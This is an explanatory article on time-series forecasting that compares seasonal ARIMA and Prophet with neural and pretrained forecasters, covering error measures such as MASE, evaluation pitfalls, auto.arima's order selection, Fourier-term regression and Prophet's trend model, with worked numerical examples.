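# ARIMA and Prophet compared with learned forecasters on long-horizon and nonlinear time series

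## Time series, forecast horizons and measures of error

A time series is a record of one quantity at regular intervals, such as a shop's monthly sales, a city's hourly electricity demand or the daily price of a currency. Forecasting a time series means estimating its future values. For decades, people did this mostly with small statistical models. Two of the best known are ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average), which the statisticians George Box and Gwilym Jenkins popularised in the 1970s, and Prophet, which Facebook released as free software in 2017. Both estimate a small number of parameters using only the series being forecast. The newer learned forecasters are neural networks trained on thousands or even millions of other series. Comparing the two approaches requires defining some terms and, with more difficulty, agreeing on what counts as a small error.

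### One series and its parts

Suppose a kiosk sold the following numbers of boxes of ice cream.

| | Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul | Aug | Sep | Oct | Nov | Dec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 40 | 42 | 55 | 70 | 90 | 120 | 140 | 135 | 95 | 65 | 48 | 50 |
| 2025 | 44 | 48 | 59 | 78 | 96 | 130 | 148 | 141 | 99 | 73 | 50 | 56 |

Sales in every month of 2025 were higher than in the same month of 2024, by six boxes on average. This slow rise is the trend. Sales also peak each July and bottom out each January. This is seasonality, with a seasonal period of 12 because the pattern repeats after twelve observations, and the table holds two full seasonal cycles. The remaining variation is noise. For example, June sales rose by ten boxes and November sales by two, for no reason that anyone could have used to predict them. However, Hewamalage, Ackermann and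 Bergmeir (2022) point out in *Forecast evaluation for data scientists* that neither trend nor seasonality has a precise formal definition. In practice, both are smoothed versions of the series.

A series is stationary when its statistical behaviour does not depend on the date, meaning that any run of consecutive values has the same joint probability distribution wherever the run starts. The kiosk's sales are not stationary, because July sales are very different from January sales. Subtracting from each month of 2025 the value twelve months earlier gives 4, 6, 4, 8 and so on, with no season left. ARIMA uses this operation, called differencing, to remove trend and seasonality, but a neural network can take differenced data as input too.

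Autocorrelation is the correlation between a series and its own values a fixed number of steps earlier. The lag is that number of steps. The kiosk's autocorrelation is strongly positive at lag 12, because each July resembles the one before, and negative at lag 6.

### Two kinds of long horizon

The forecast horizon is how many steps ahead a forecast reaches. If the kiosk's owner makes monthly forecasts at the end of December 2025, the forecast for March 2026 has h = 3, and a forecast for all of 2026 extends to H = 12.

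Researchers have not agreed on when a horizon becomes long. *GIFT-Eval* (Aksu, Woo and colleagues, 2024), a widely used benchmark, takes a short horizon for most datasets and multiplies it by 10 and by 15 to get "medium" and "long" ones. Its horizons range from 6 to 900 steps. *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks, instead uses horizons that forecasters might need in practice, such as 168 steps for hourly energy demand and 30 for daily retail sales.

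The difference between the number of steps in a forecast and the length of time it covers matters a good deal for ARIMA and Prophet. A forecast of 720 hourly steps covers only a month. The trend barely changes in that time, and two years of history contain about 730 daily cycles to learn from. The task is hard because daily, weekly and yearly patterns overlap, and because a method that feeds its own one-step predictions back in must do so hundreds of times, carrying early errors forward.

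A four-year forecast of monthly data covers only 48 steps, but those steps span four yearly cycles, long enough for the trend to turn and the seasonal pattern to drift. The history may hold very few cycles from which to estimate either. Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula?*, ran AutoARIMA, software that chooses an ARIMA model automatically, on 400 simulated seasonal series of 24 months each. Even with the period set to 12, it chose a seasonal model for none of them. A good result on a 720-hour forecast is therefore weak evidence about a four-year monthly forecast, and vice versa.

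### Two meanings of nonlinear

"Nonlinear" also has two meanings. A series is nonlinear in time when its trend is a curved or broken function of the date. Ebrahim and colleagues simulate two examples: logistic growth, which climbs and then flattens out, and a level that jumps once by ten times the standard deviation of the noise.

A series has nonlinear dynamics when its next value depends nonlinearly on its past values. A simple example is the threshold autoregressive model (SETAR), one of the methods in the simulation study *Global Models for Time Series Forecasting* (2020). It applies one linear rule when a past value is below a threshold and a different one when that value is above it. For example, the next value might depend only on the current value y, and not on the date, equalling 20 + 0.9y when y is at most 100 and 150 − 0.5y when y is higher. Starting from 110, the series goes to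 95, then 105.5, then 97.25, and settles into alternating between about 97 and 107.

A series can be nonlinear in time and still have linear dynamics. Sales that grow by 5% every month follow an ever steeper curve, but each value is 1.05 times the one before. A model's success on curved trends is therefore no evidence that it can handle thresholds, or vice versa.

### The methods

The simplest method worth running is the naive forecast, which repeats the last observation at every horizon. The seasonal naive forecast repeats the value from one seasonal period earlier, so the kiosk's forecast for July 2026 is 148, the figure for July 2025. According to *Low-hanging fruit*, a chapter of a demand-forecasting textbook, the naive forecast is optimal for a random walk (each value equals the previous one plus unpredictable noise), and the seasonal naive forecast is optimal when each value equals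 the one a full cycle earlier plus noise. The chapter also cites a finding by the forecasting researcher Steve Morlidge that, across multiple businesses, half of the forecasts did not improve on the naive one.

Exponential smoothing predicts future values from a weighted average of past values, with weights that shrink geometrically as the values age. Fuller versions smooth a trend and a seasonal pattern in the same way, and the program AutoETS picks a version automatically. Theta, which won the M3 forecasting competition, removes the seasonal pattern, averages a straight-line extrapolation with an exponential smoothing forecast, and puts the seasonal pattern back.

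ARIMA models the next value as a linear combination of recent values and recent forecast errors, usually after differencing. Seasonal ARIMA adds terms for values and errors from one or more whole seasonal periods earlier. Prophet instead models the series as a function of the date, usually with a trend of straight segments that meet at changepoints, plus repeating seasonal patterns and separate holiday effects. It has no terms for past values, so it can follow a trend that changes slope over time but cannot by itself represent nonlinear dynamics.

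Developers usually train a forecasting neural network on one dataset, from which they cut many pairs of past and future windows. DeepAR, N-BEATS and PatchTST are well-known designs. A pretrained forecaster, or time-series foundation model, trains once on a huge mixture of datasets and then forecasts new series without further fitting. Google's TimesFM-3, released on 31 August 2026, has 330 million parameters and was trained on more than a trillion data points. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a technical report from September, ranks TimesFM-3 first on fev-bench, with Chronos-2, TiRex-2 and Toto-2.0 close behind.

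These families differ partly in how many series share one set of parameters. A local model is fitted to a single series, as ARIMA, Prophet and exponential smoothing ordinarily are, while a global model shares its parameters across many series. The terms describe how a model is fitted, so a neural network can be either, but in practice the choice depends on the number of parameters. *Criteria for Classifying Forecasting Methods* (2022) explains that one series holds too little data to fit more than a few parameters reliably, whereas a large enough collection of related series can support millions.

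*Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series* (2020) proves that a global algorithm can express any set of forecasts that a local one can, even though a global model applies one function to every series. The function takes each series' own past as its input, so different pasts can lead to entirely different forecasts. The proof does not show that training will find such a function.

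### Measuring the error

Most of the comparisons between these methods use the mean absolute scaled error, or MASE, which Hyndman and Koehler (2006) proposed in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*. It divides the average size of the forecast errors by the average error that a naive rule would have made on the training data:

$$\text{MASE}=\frac{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\left|y_{T+h}-\hat{y}_{T+h}\right|}{\frac{1}{T-m}\sum_{t=m+1}^{T}\left|y_t-y_{t-m}\right|}$$

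Here y is an actual value, ŷ a forecast, T the length of the training data and m the seasonal period. Setting m = 1 gives the plain naive rule.

For the kiosk, the twelve year-on-year differences add up to 72, so the denominator is 72 / 12 = 6. Suppose a model forecasts 47, 52 and 66 for the first three months of 2026, and actual sales are 50, 50 and 62. The absolute errors are 3, 2 and 4, their mean is 3, and MASE is 3 / 6 = 0.5. The seasonal naive forecasts of 44, 48 and 59 are off by 6, 2 and 3, which gives a MASE of 0.61.

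So the seasonal naive rule does not score exactly 1 on new data, and a MASE above 1 does not show that a method was less accurate than the rule. This is easy to misread at long horizons because, with m = 1, the numerator may average errors many steps ahead while the denominator averages one-step errors. The textbook chapter *Error measures* cites competitive methods that scored 1.38 on monthly data and 2.28 on yearly data. The denominator can also be unstable when the history is short. Ebrahim and colleagues simulated series from one seasonal ARIMA process and found that the denominator's standard deviation across series was a third of its mean with 24 months of history, the length the kiosk has, and 9% of its mean with 200 months.

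A fairer way to compare a model with the benchmark is to divide the model's error by the benchmark's error on the same test data. For the kiosk's model, this ratio is 3 / 3.67, or 0.82, and subtracting it from 1 gives a skill score of 0.18. Shchur and colleagues take the geometric mean of such ratios across tasks before subtracting from 1, so halving the error on one task and doubling it on another cancel out.

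Several other measures recur in the literature.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| MAPE | Mean of the absolute errors, each as a percentage of the actual value. |
| sMAPE | The same, but with the average of forecast and actual value as the divisor. |
| OWA | The M4 competition's score: the average of a method's sMAPE and MASE, each relative to a naive forecast with seasonal adjustment. Below 1 beats that forecast. |
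| Squared error on standardised data | Mean squared error after subtracting the training mean and dividing by the training standard deviation. |
| CRPS | The distance between a whole predicted distribution and the outcome, lower being better. For a single-valued forecast it equals the absolute error. |
| Coverage | The share of outcomes inside a prediction interval. An 80% interval should contain about 80% of them. |

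Percentage error measures have flaws that are easy to miss. *Error measures* illustrates one with a fair die. The average roll is 3.5, but always forecasting 3.5 gives an expected MAPE of 71%, while always forecasting 2 gives 52%. Choosing models by MAPE therefore favors those that forecast too low. When the actual value is zero, sMAPE gives every positive forecast an error of 200%, whether the forecast was 1 or 1,000.

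Standardised squared error, the usual measure in neural-network papers on long horizons, has a different defect. It means little on its own. One standard test is to forecast exchange rates 720 days ahead. The paper that introduced the neural network Autoformer reported an error of 1.447 on this test, lower than any competitor it tested. Hewamalage and colleagues ran the naive forecast on the same data and got 0.817.

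Coverage alone is not enough to judge prediction intervals, because wide enough intervals will contain every observed value. Researchers therefore also report the intervals' width, or use a score such as CRPS that penalises needless width.

### When two measures disagree

Absolute and squared error can rank the same two forecasts in opposite orders, which is easy to see in a series of mostly zeros. For example, a spare part might sell nothing in seven months out of ten and five units in each of the other three.

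| Forecast for every month | Mean absolute error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| 1.5 (the average) | 2.1 | 5.25 |

The median of a distribution minimises expected absolute error, and the mean minimises expected squared error. Because the median here is 0, always forecasting zero gives the lowest expected absolute error, while forecasting the average gives the lowest expected squared error. A shop that stocked to the zero forecast would never have the part.

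MASE is based on absolute error, so it favours forecasts of the median over forecasts of the mean. TimesFM-3 reports a median, while ARIMA's standard forecast is a mean. On simulated demand with about 70% zeros, Ebrahim and colleagues found that TimesFM-3 had a MASE of 0.68 to 0.78, depending on the length of the history, against 0.92 to 1.00 for AutoARIMA. An all-zero forecast scored 0.67 to 0.72, so TimesFM-3's lower MASE is weak evidence that it predicted demand better. On the squared-error counterpart of MASE, which favours the mean, AutoARIMA did better, with 0.70 to 0.77 against 0.77 to 0.81 for TimesFM-3.

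### Testing on later data

A model can fit its training data arbitrarily closely, so it has to be tested on other data. For forecasts, the test data should come after the training data, because real forecasters have only the past to work from. The simplest test is to train the model on all data up to one date, the forecast origin, and score its forecasts for the period that follows. But an unusual period, such as a freak summer, can distort the result from a single origin. Rolling-origin evaluation repeats the test from successively later origins and averages the errors. For example, the kiosk's owner forecasts January to March using data through December, then February to April once the January figure is in.

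Long horizons use up test data quickly. Aksu and colleagues set aside the last 10% of each dataset and divide it into non-overlapping windows. A year of hourly data then leaves 876 hours for testing, enough for only one 720-hour forecast.

Information from the future can leak into training when researchers process a series before dividing it into training and test periods. Hewamalage and colleagues demonstrated this on a simulated random walk, where no method can beat the naive forecast except by luck. They split the series into slow and fast components, forecast each component and added the results. When they computed the components from the whole series, including the test period, the root mean squared error was 3.12, apparently better than the naive forecast's 3.46. When they recomputed the components from the training data alone at each forecast origin, the error rose to 5.65. Smoothing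 or rescaling a series before dividing it can cause the same kind of leak.

Hewamalage and colleagues accept an exception to the rule about order. They allow ordinary cross-validation, which draws test points at random from the whole record, for purely autoregressive models on stationary series, provided that the model's errors have no autocorrelation. Sales, traffic and electricity demand series are seldom stationary without preprocessing.

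Pretrained forecasters are hard to test fairly on public series, which may already be in their training data. In *Evaluating time series foundation model claims* (2026), the statistician Rob Hyndman advises organisations to ignore the leaderboards and run a rolling-origin test on their own data, against a well-implemented statistical baseline.

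## How seasonal ARIMA produces a forecast

A seasonal ARIMA forecast is a weighted sum of past values and past errors. Nau (2014), in *Introduction to ARIMA models*, traces the mathematics to filtering methods that Norbert Wiener and others developed in electrical engineering in the 1930s and 1940s. Box and Jenkins then worked out a systematic way to apply those methods to business and economic data. The *Further reading* page of OTexts' online forecasting textbook still recommends their 1970 book, *Time Series Analysis: Forecasting and Control*, now in its fifth edition.

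### The parts of the model

An autoregressive model regresses a series on its own past. The simplest version uses only the previous value:

$$y_t = c + \phi\,y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

Here c and φ are constants that the forecaster estimates, and ε is the error, the part of each value that the model could not predict. If c is 40 and φ is 0.6, the series fluctuates around 100, because 40 + 0.6 × 100 = 100. After a value of 120, the forecast for the next step is 40 + 0.6 × 120 = 112, and the one after that is 107.2. Each step removes 40% of the remaining distance to 100. A model with p autoregressive terms uses the last p values.

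Moving-average terms use past errors instead. The name is confusing, since these terms do not average the series. With one such term, the model is

$$y_t = c + \varepsilon_t + \theta\,\varepsilon_{t-1}$$

A moving-average term can describe an event such as a delivery that slips from Monday to Tuesday. Monday's sales fall short of the forecast, Tuesday's exceed it by a similar amount, and by Wednesday the delay has no effect. A negative moving-average coefficient θ reproduces this pattern. With q moving-average terms, a shock affects the series for q further steps and then disappears, whereas in an autoregressive model it fades gradually.

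Both kinds of term suit stationary series. If a series is not stationary, ARIMA differences it, forecasts the differences, and sums them to forecast the original series. The "integrated" in the name refers to this summing, and d is the number of times the model takes differences.

*Automatic Time Series Forecasting* (Hyndman and Khandakar, 2008) gives an example using 125 months of US ten-year bond yields. The software selected a model with one difference and one moving-average term, with θ = 0.322. The forecast for next month is this month's yield plus 0.322 times this month's forecast error. If the model had predicted 4.0% and the yield was 4.5%, the next forecast would be 4.5 + 0.322 × 0.5, or about 4.66%. The forecast for every later month would also be 4.66%, because the expected value of each future error is zero.

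Seasonal terms repeat these operations at lags of whole seasonal periods. Penn State's course page *Seasonal Models* uses sales of cooling fans to explain why a model usually needs short lags as well. Sales from the same month last year show how fans normally sell at this time of year, while sales from the last month or two show how well they are selling this year.

### The equation

Statisticians write all this compactly with the backshift operator B, which moves a series back one step, so that By(t) = y(t−1) and B¹²y(t) = y(t−12). An ordinary difference is then (1 − B)y(t), and a seasonal difference for monthly data is (1 − B¹²)y(t). The full model, ARIMA(p,d,q)(P,D,Q)m, is

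$$\Phi(B^m)\,\phi(B)\,(1-B^m)^D(1-B)^d\,y_t = c + \Theta(B^m)\,\theta(B)\,\varepsilon_t$$

where

$$\phi(B)=1-\phi_1B-\dots-\phi_pB^p,\qquad \theta(B)=1+\theta_1B+\dots+\theta_qB^q$$

and the capital letters stand for the same kind of polynomial in Bᵐ, with P and Q terms. In words: difference the series d times at lag 1 and D times at lag m. The result equals a constant, plus a weighted sum of its own earlier values, plus a new error and a weighted sum of earlier errors.

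Seasonal and first differencing can be applied in either order. Lecture notes from Florida State University show that both orders give y(t) − y(t−1) − y(t−12) + y(t−13) for a monthly series. The ice-cream kiosk's sales were 2 boxes above the previous year's in November 2025 and 6 above in December, so the doubly differenced value for December is 6 − 2 = 4.

Because the polynomials multiply, short and seasonal terms interact without extra parameters. An autoregressive coefficient of 0.6 at lag 1 and another of 0.5 at lag 12 give

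$$(1-0.6B)(1-0.5B^{12}) = 1-0.6B-0.5B^{12}+0.3B^{13}$$

so the forecast puts a weight of 0.6 on last month, 0.5 on the same month last year and −0.3 on the month before that. The negative weight avoids double counting, since last year's value already reflects the month that came before it.

Several familiar methods are special cases. With the constant set to zero:

| Model | Next forecast |
|---|---|
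| ARIMA(0,1,0) | The last value, which is the naive forecast |
| ARIMA(0,0,0)(0,1,0)₁₂ | The value twelve months earlier, which is the seasonal naive forecast |
| ARIMA(0,1,1) | The last value plus a multiple of the last error, which is simple exponential smoothing when θ is between −1 and 0 |
| ARIMA(1,0,0)(0,1,0)₁₂ | The value twelve months earlier plus a fraction of last month's year-on-year change |
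| ARIMA(0,1,1)(0,1,1)₁₂ | The last value, plus the change between the same two months last year, plus corrections for errors at lags 1, 12 and 13 |

The last of these has only two coefficients to estimate besides the error variance, although it uses terms from up to thirteen months earlier. Sign conventions vary, so coefficients from different sources are not always comparable. *Seasonal Models* (Gu, 2024) writes the moving-average polynomials with minus signs, so a θ of 0.4 there is −0.4 in R, the statistical programming language that Hyndman and Khandakar used.

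### A forecast by hand

Take the fourth model in the table with a coefficient of 0.6. Multiplying out (1 − 0.6B)(1 − B¹²)y(t) = ε(t) and rearranging gives

$$y_t = y_{t-12} + 0.6\,(y_{t-1}-y_{t-13}) + \varepsilon_t$$

Suppose a shop sold 120 units last January and 118 last February. It has just finished a December in which it sold 150, against 140 in the December before. The forecast for next January starts from last January's 120 and adds 0.6 of December's year-on-year gain:

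120 + 0.6 × (150 − 140) = 126.

February needs a January figure, which does not exist yet, so the model uses its own forecast:

118 + 0.6 × (126 − 120) = 121.6.

This is an iterated forecast, in which each one-step prediction is used to compute the next. The lead over the same month last year shrinks from 10 units in December to 6 in January, 3.6 in February and 2.16 in March. It keeps shrinking after that, so the forecasts soon become almost identical to last year's values.

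If January's sales turn out to be 130, the shop can replace the 126 with that figure and get a new February forecast of 118 + 0.6 × 10 = 124, without estimating anything again. The software also estimates the variance of ε and uses it to calculate prediction intervals, which for this model widen as the horizon lengthens.

The calculation doesn't account for why December was good, so a permanent gain in customers and a one-off Christmas promotion would produce the same forecast.

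### Choosing the orders automatically

Analysts traditionally chose p, q, P and Q by studying autocorrelation plots, which is impractical for a business that has to forecast a thousand product lines every month. Hyndman and Khandakar designed their procedure, the `auto.arima` function in R's forecast package, for this situation. Much of the software labeled AutoARIMA in benchmarks is based on it.

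The function first determines how much differencing to apply. The 2008 version used the Canova-Hansen test to choose between zero and one seasonal difference. The current version instead measures the strength of the seasonality. It splits the series into a trend, a seasonal pattern and a remainder, then divides the variance of the remainder by the variance of the seasonal pattern plus the remainder, and subtracts the result from one. A value near 1 means the seasonal pattern dominates, and the function takes a seasonal difference when the value exceeds 0.64.

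The function chooses the number of ordinary differences with the KPSS test, whose null hypothesis is that the series is stationary. If the test rejects this, the function differences the series and tests again, repeating until the test no longer rejects. Hyndman and Khandakar preferred this to tests with the opposite null hypothesis, because those tend to lead to too many differences. Unnecessary differencing makes forecasts less accurate. For example, if sales fluctuate at random around 100, the best forecast is always 100, and a model that differences once and repeats the last value has twice the expected squared error.

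With d and D fixed, the function looks for the other orders by comparing models on the corrected Akaike information criterion, or AICc:

$$\text{AICc} = -2\log L + 2k + \frac{2k(k+1)}{n^*-k-1}$$

L is the model's likelihood, k is the number of parameters including the error variance, and n* is the number of observations left after differencing. Lower values of the criterion are better. It cannot be used to choose the orders of differencing, d and D, because changing either one changes the data on which the likelihood is computed.

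The penalty for extra parameters is large on short series. Three years of monthly data leave 24 observations after a seasonal difference. The shop's model has k = 2 and a penalty of 4 + 12/21, or 4.6. ARIMA(2,0,2)(1,1,1)₁₂ with a drift term, which lets the forecast rise or fall steadily, has k = 8 and a penalty of 16 + 144/15, or 25.6. The larger model would need a log-likelihood 10.5 higher to be selected.

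Fitting every possible model takes too long. Even with p and q limited to 3, and P and Q to 1, Hyndman and Khandakar count 480 candidates. Their function instead starts with four:

- ARIMA(2,d,2)(1,D,1)
- ARIMA(0,d,0)(0,D,0)
- ARIMA(1,d,0)(1,D,0)
- ARIMA(0,d,1)(0,D,1)

The search keeps the best of these models and tries its neighbours by changing one order by one, changing a pair of orders together, or adding or removing the constant. As soon as it finds a neighbour with a lower score, it moves to that model and begins again, stopping when no neighbour is better. The function's current source code, Hyndman's *R/newarima2.R* (2026), also stops the search after 94 models and rejects any model whose coefficients lie very close to the boundary of stability, where estimates become unreliable.

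Maximum likelihood estimation chooses each model's coefficients to make the observed series as probable as possible, assuming normally distributed errors. For series with more than 150 observations or a seasonal period above 12, the R function uses a faster approximation during the search, then refits the selected model by maximum likelihood.

A stepwise search can miss the best-scoring model, and the documentation advises switching off both the stepwise search and the approximation when there is only one series to fit and time to spare. A lower AICc does not guarantee a better forecast. Hyndman and Khandakar report that ARIMA was more accurate than exponential smoothing on the annual series of the M3 competition, but less accurate on the seasonal ones. Hyndman suggested that ARIMA did worse on the seasonal series because it has far more models to choose from, and choosing among them adds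 uncertainty.

Hyndman and Khandakar took logarithms of 240 months of visitor arrivals in Australia, since ARIMA assumes that errors have a constant variance. Their function then selected ARIMA(1,1,1)(2,0,0)₁₂ with drift. The test did not indicate a seasonal difference, so the seasonal autoregressive terms capture the seasonal pattern, with coefficients of 0.47 and 0.48. In effect, the model forecasts each monthly change as roughly an average of the changes in the same month one and two years earlier. The drift adds growth of about 1.1% a month.

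### Default limits

The main packages share most of their default limits. R's forecast package, the newer R package *fable* (O'Hara-Wild, Hyndman and Wang, 2026) and the Python library StatsForecast all limit p and q to at most 5, P and Q to at most 2, d to at most 2 and D to at most 1. All three use AICc by default. fable also limits p + q + P + Q to at most 6. The other two cap that sum at 5, but according to their documentation the cap applies only when the user turns off the stepwise search.

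*AutoARIMA Comparison (Prophet and pmdarima)*, a tutorial from Nixtla, the company behind StatsForecast, describes the library's AutoARIMA as a mirror of Hyndman's R function. However, the R function reads the seasonal period from the data object, while StatsForecast defaults to a period of 1, meaning no seasonality. Users with monthly data need to set it to 12.

AutoARIMA results also depend on the implementation. Nixtla compared its version with pmdarima, another Python package, on 48-hour forecasts of two hourly series. Their mean absolute errors were 20.3 and 24.7, respectively. Two series are too few to establish which package is better.

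### Too little history

The kiosk has 24 months of sales and an obvious July peak, but `auto.arima` would give it a non-seasonal model because of two rules in *R/newarima2.R*. The function considers a seasonal difference only if the series is longer than two seasonal periods, and it limits P and Q to the number of observations divided by three times the period, rounded down. For monthly data, a seasonal difference therefore requires at least 25 observations, and a nonzero P or Q requires at least 36.

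| Months of history | Seasonal difference | Highest P and Q |
|---|---|---|
| 24 or fewer | No | 0 |
| 25 to 35 | If the strength measure is high enough | 0 |
| 36 to 71 | If the strength measure is high enough | 1 |
| 72 or more | If the strength measure is high enough | 2 |

StatsForecast mirrors this code, which presumably explains why its AutoARIMA never chose a seasonal model for the 24-month series that Ebrahim and colleagues simulated. Falling back to a non-seasonal model on those series led to its largest failures. The fable package requires at least two full cycles and warns when it reverts to a non-seasonal model.

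The rules are cautious for good reason, since 24 months contain only two Julys. But they apply only to the automatic choice, so the kiosk's owner can set D = 1 by hand to make the function take a seasonal difference. Even if it adds no other terms, the forecast will be at least as sensible as repeating last year's sales.

### Breaks and gaps

A sudden change near the end of the history causes a different problem. Suppose the shop's latest December sales had been 180 instead of 150 because a competitor closed, and that sales will stay 30 units higher. The model forecasts 120 + 0.6 × 40 = 144 for January, when the right figure would be 126 + 30 = 156. For February it forecasts 132.4, when the right figure would be 151.6. The shortfall grows from 12 to about 19 units because the model's forecasts shrink the jump at the same rate as any other deviation.

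Adding an ordinary difference would carry the whole jump forward. That would be right here but wrong after a one-off promotion, and one unusual month is not enough to tell a lasting change from a temporary one. If the owner knows that the competitor closed, the best option is to add a variable that equals 0 before the closure and 1 afterwards. ARIMA software accepts such extra variables, called regressors.

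Breaks further back in the series can also distort the estimated coefficients, and a longer series is more likely to contain them. The textbook section *Forecasting very long time series* argues that real data never come exactly from the models forecasters use. A model is often a good enough approximation for up to about 200 observations, but with many more, the differences between the model and the data begin to show.

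Missing values do less damage if their places remain in the series, because R's likelihood calculation can skip over them. Deleting the empty rows, however, shifts the seasonal lags. If the shop has no figure for March 2025 and someone removes that row, the value twelve rows before July 2025 is from June 2024 instead of July 2024.

### Long and multiple seasonal periods

Seasonal ARIMA allows only one seasonal period, m. Hourly electricity demand has three: a day (24 hours), a week (168 hours) and a year (about 8,766 hours on average). Since 24 divides 168, a model with m = 168 could in principle cover both the daily and weekly patterns. According to the course notes *Harmonic predictors and multiple seasonality*, the same approach for half-hourly data, where a week has 336 observations, would need at least 1,000 observations to learn much about the seasonality and would be slow to estimate.

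The yearly period is too long for R's ARIMA functions, which accept periods up to 350 but usually run out of memory above about 200, according to OTexts' *Dynamic harmonic regression*. A longer period does not add parameters, as Hyndman noted in a post that R-bloggers (2010) republished. A seasonal coefficient is one number at any lag. But the standard calculation tracks every lag up to the longest, using a square matrix with that many rows and columns. At lag 8,766, the matrix has about 77 million entries.

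Seasonal ARIMA can fail to fit daily data with a yearly pattern. Sivakumar, Mithra and Samy (2026), in *A Fourier Based Dynamic Harmonic Regression Framework*, fitted it to monthly temperatures in India and got a mean absolute error of 0.547 °C. When they tried it on daily minimum temperatures in Melbourne, with a seasonal period of 365, the estimation did not converge.

The yearly lag would be a poor choice even with more memory. A lag of 8,766 hours is 365 days and 6 hours, so it compares noon today with 6 a.m. a year ago. A lag of exactly 365 days matches the hour but compares a Monday with a Sunday, and the weather on a given day last year is a poor guide to the weather on that day this year. Weekly data have a related problem, because a year has about 52.18 weeks and `auto.arima` rounds the period to 52.

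### Fourier terms with ARIMA errors

The usual repair is to take the seasonality out of the ARIMA model and describe it with sine and cosine waves, called Fourier terms. The forecaster uses these as regressors and fits a non-seasonal ARIMA model to whatever they leave unexplained. For a single period m, the equation is

$$y_t = c + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[\alpha_k\sin\!\left(\frac{2\pi kt}{m}\right)+\beta_k\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi kt}{m}\right)\right] + z_t$$

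where z follows the ARIMA model. This is dynamic harmonic regression. The first pair of waves completes one cycle per seasonal period, the second pair two, and so on. A small K gives a smooth seasonal curve and a larger K allows sharper peaks. Additional periods simply get their own waves, and m need not be a whole number, so 52.18 weeks is no difficulty.

Forecasting is straightforward because the waves have known values at every future date. Suppose a call centre's seasonal curve is 200 calls at 10:00 and 210 at 10:05, and z, the deviation from the curve, is autoregressive with a coefficient of 0.6. If 220 calls arrive at 10:00, 20 above the curve, the forecast for 10:05 is 210 + 0.6 × 20 = 222. Further ahead, the correction shrinks towards zero and the forecast approaches the curve.

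OTexts' *Complex seasonality* applies the method to calls to a North American bank, counted in five-minute intervals on weekdays between 7:00 and 21:05. Each day has 169 intervals and each week 845. The textbook joins each working day directly to the next, because the bank records no calls overnight and every day has the same number of intervals. Ten pairs of waves describe the daily pattern and five the weekly one. The model drops one weekly pair because it duplicates a daily pair, since 845 is five times 169. With four coefficients for short-term dynamics and a constant, the model has 33 parameters.

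AICc can help choose K. In the OTexts example of monthly spending in Australian cafés and restaurants, K = 5 gave the lowest AICc of all values from 1 to 6. With long seasonal periods, though, AICc tends to select too many waves, and the numbers of waves in the textbook's bank example were chosen by judgement.

The same equation can include other regressors. A second example in *Complex seasonality* models half-hourly electricity demand in the Australian state of Victoria using daily, weekly and yearly waves, an indicator for working days, and temperature. Demand rises in both cold and hot weather, so the model uses one slope for temperature below 18 °C and another above it. The yearly pattern needs only three pairs of waves, although a year has more than 17,000 half-hours. Forecasting demand with this model requires a temperature forecast. OTexts calls the model crude because its errors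 still contain much unused information.

The main drawback of Fourier terms is that their waves keep the same size throughout the history and the forecast, so the seasonal pattern stays fixed. Seasonal ARIMA updates its pattern as new cycles arrive. According to the textbook, the drawback is minor except for long series, because seasonality usually changes little.

TBATS, which De Livera, Hyndman and Snyder introduced in 2011, lets the waves change gradually. It combines them with exponential smoothing for the trend and a small autoregressive and moving-average model for the remaining errors, and it chooses all the settings automatically. According to lecture slides from the University of New Mexico, its prediction intervals are often too wide, and it is very slow on long series.

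MSTL is a simpler method that splits the series into a trend and one component for each seasonal period, forecasts each component separately and adds the results. In a tutorial on 32,896 hours of electricity demand in the eastern United States, Nixtla used AutoARIMA for the trend and the seasonal naive rule for the daily and weekly components. The combination reduced MASE by about 35% compared with the seasonal naive forecast alone, though the test covered only one day.

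## How Prophet produces a forecast

Prophet models seasonality with Fourier terms, as dynamic harmonic regression does, but it does not fit an ARIMA model to the residuals. Sean Taylor and Ben Letham designed it at Facebook, which needed more forecasts than its trained forecasters could produce. They wanted a model that an analyst could correct using knowledge of the business, without knowing what a moving-average order is (Taylor and Letham, 2017, *Forecasting at Scale*). The software is still maintained, and Facebook's *Prophet* page on the Python Package Index lists version 1.5.0, from October 2026.

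### Three curves added together

The model is a sum:

$$y(t) = g(t) + s(t) + h(t) + \varepsilon_t$$

Here g is the trend, s the seasonal pattern and h the effect of holidays (not the forecast horizon). The error ε is normally distributed noise, independent across observations. The other three terms depend only on the date. To forecast a future day, the software adds the values of these three terms for that day. It can forecast day 300 without first forecasting day 299, so the forecast is not iterated, and the same fitted model works for every horizon.

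The equation for the default trend, with its straight segments, is

$$g(t)=\Big(k+\sum_{j:\,s_j\le t}\delta_j\Big)\,t+\Big(m+\sum_{j:\,s_j\le t}\gamma_j\Big),\qquad \gamma_j=-s_j\,\delta_j$$

Here k is the initial growth rate, and m is the level at time zero (not the seasonal period). The growth rate changes by δ_j at each changepoint date s_j. The γ terms keep the trend continuous.

Suppose an online shop starts with 100 orders a day, and orders grow by 0.5 a day. On day 200 the growth rate changes by −0.3, to 0.2. The trend has by then reached 100 + 0.5 × 200 = 200. If only the slope changed, the formula would give 100 + 0.2 × 200 = 140, a drop of 60 orders overnight. The correction is γ = −200 × (−0.3) = 60, which closes the gap exactly. The trend on day 300 is

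(0.5 − 0.3) × 300 + (100 + 60) = 220.

If day 300 falls on a weekday that usually brings 8 fewer orders than average, and is also a holiday that adds 15, the forecast is 220 − 8 + 15 = 227 orders.

### Seasonality and holidays

Each seasonal pattern is a Fourier series, a sum of N pairs of sine and cosine waves. Taylor and Letham found that N = 3 for the weekly pattern and N = 10 for the yearly one worked well for most problems, and these are still the defaults. Three pairs can reproduce any weekly pattern in daily data, because their six coefficients and the average level from the trend give seven numbers for seven days. The shortest wave in the yearly pattern lasts 36.5 days, so that pattern cannot follow a spike of two or three days at Christmas.

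Holiday terms model spikes on holidays, including those whose dates change from year to year. Thanksgiving in the United States, for example, fell on 26 November in 2015 and on 24 November in 2016. Each holiday has one coefficient, κ, which the model adds only on the listed dates, so the holiday's effect is the same every year. Users can also add days on either side, each with its own coefficient.

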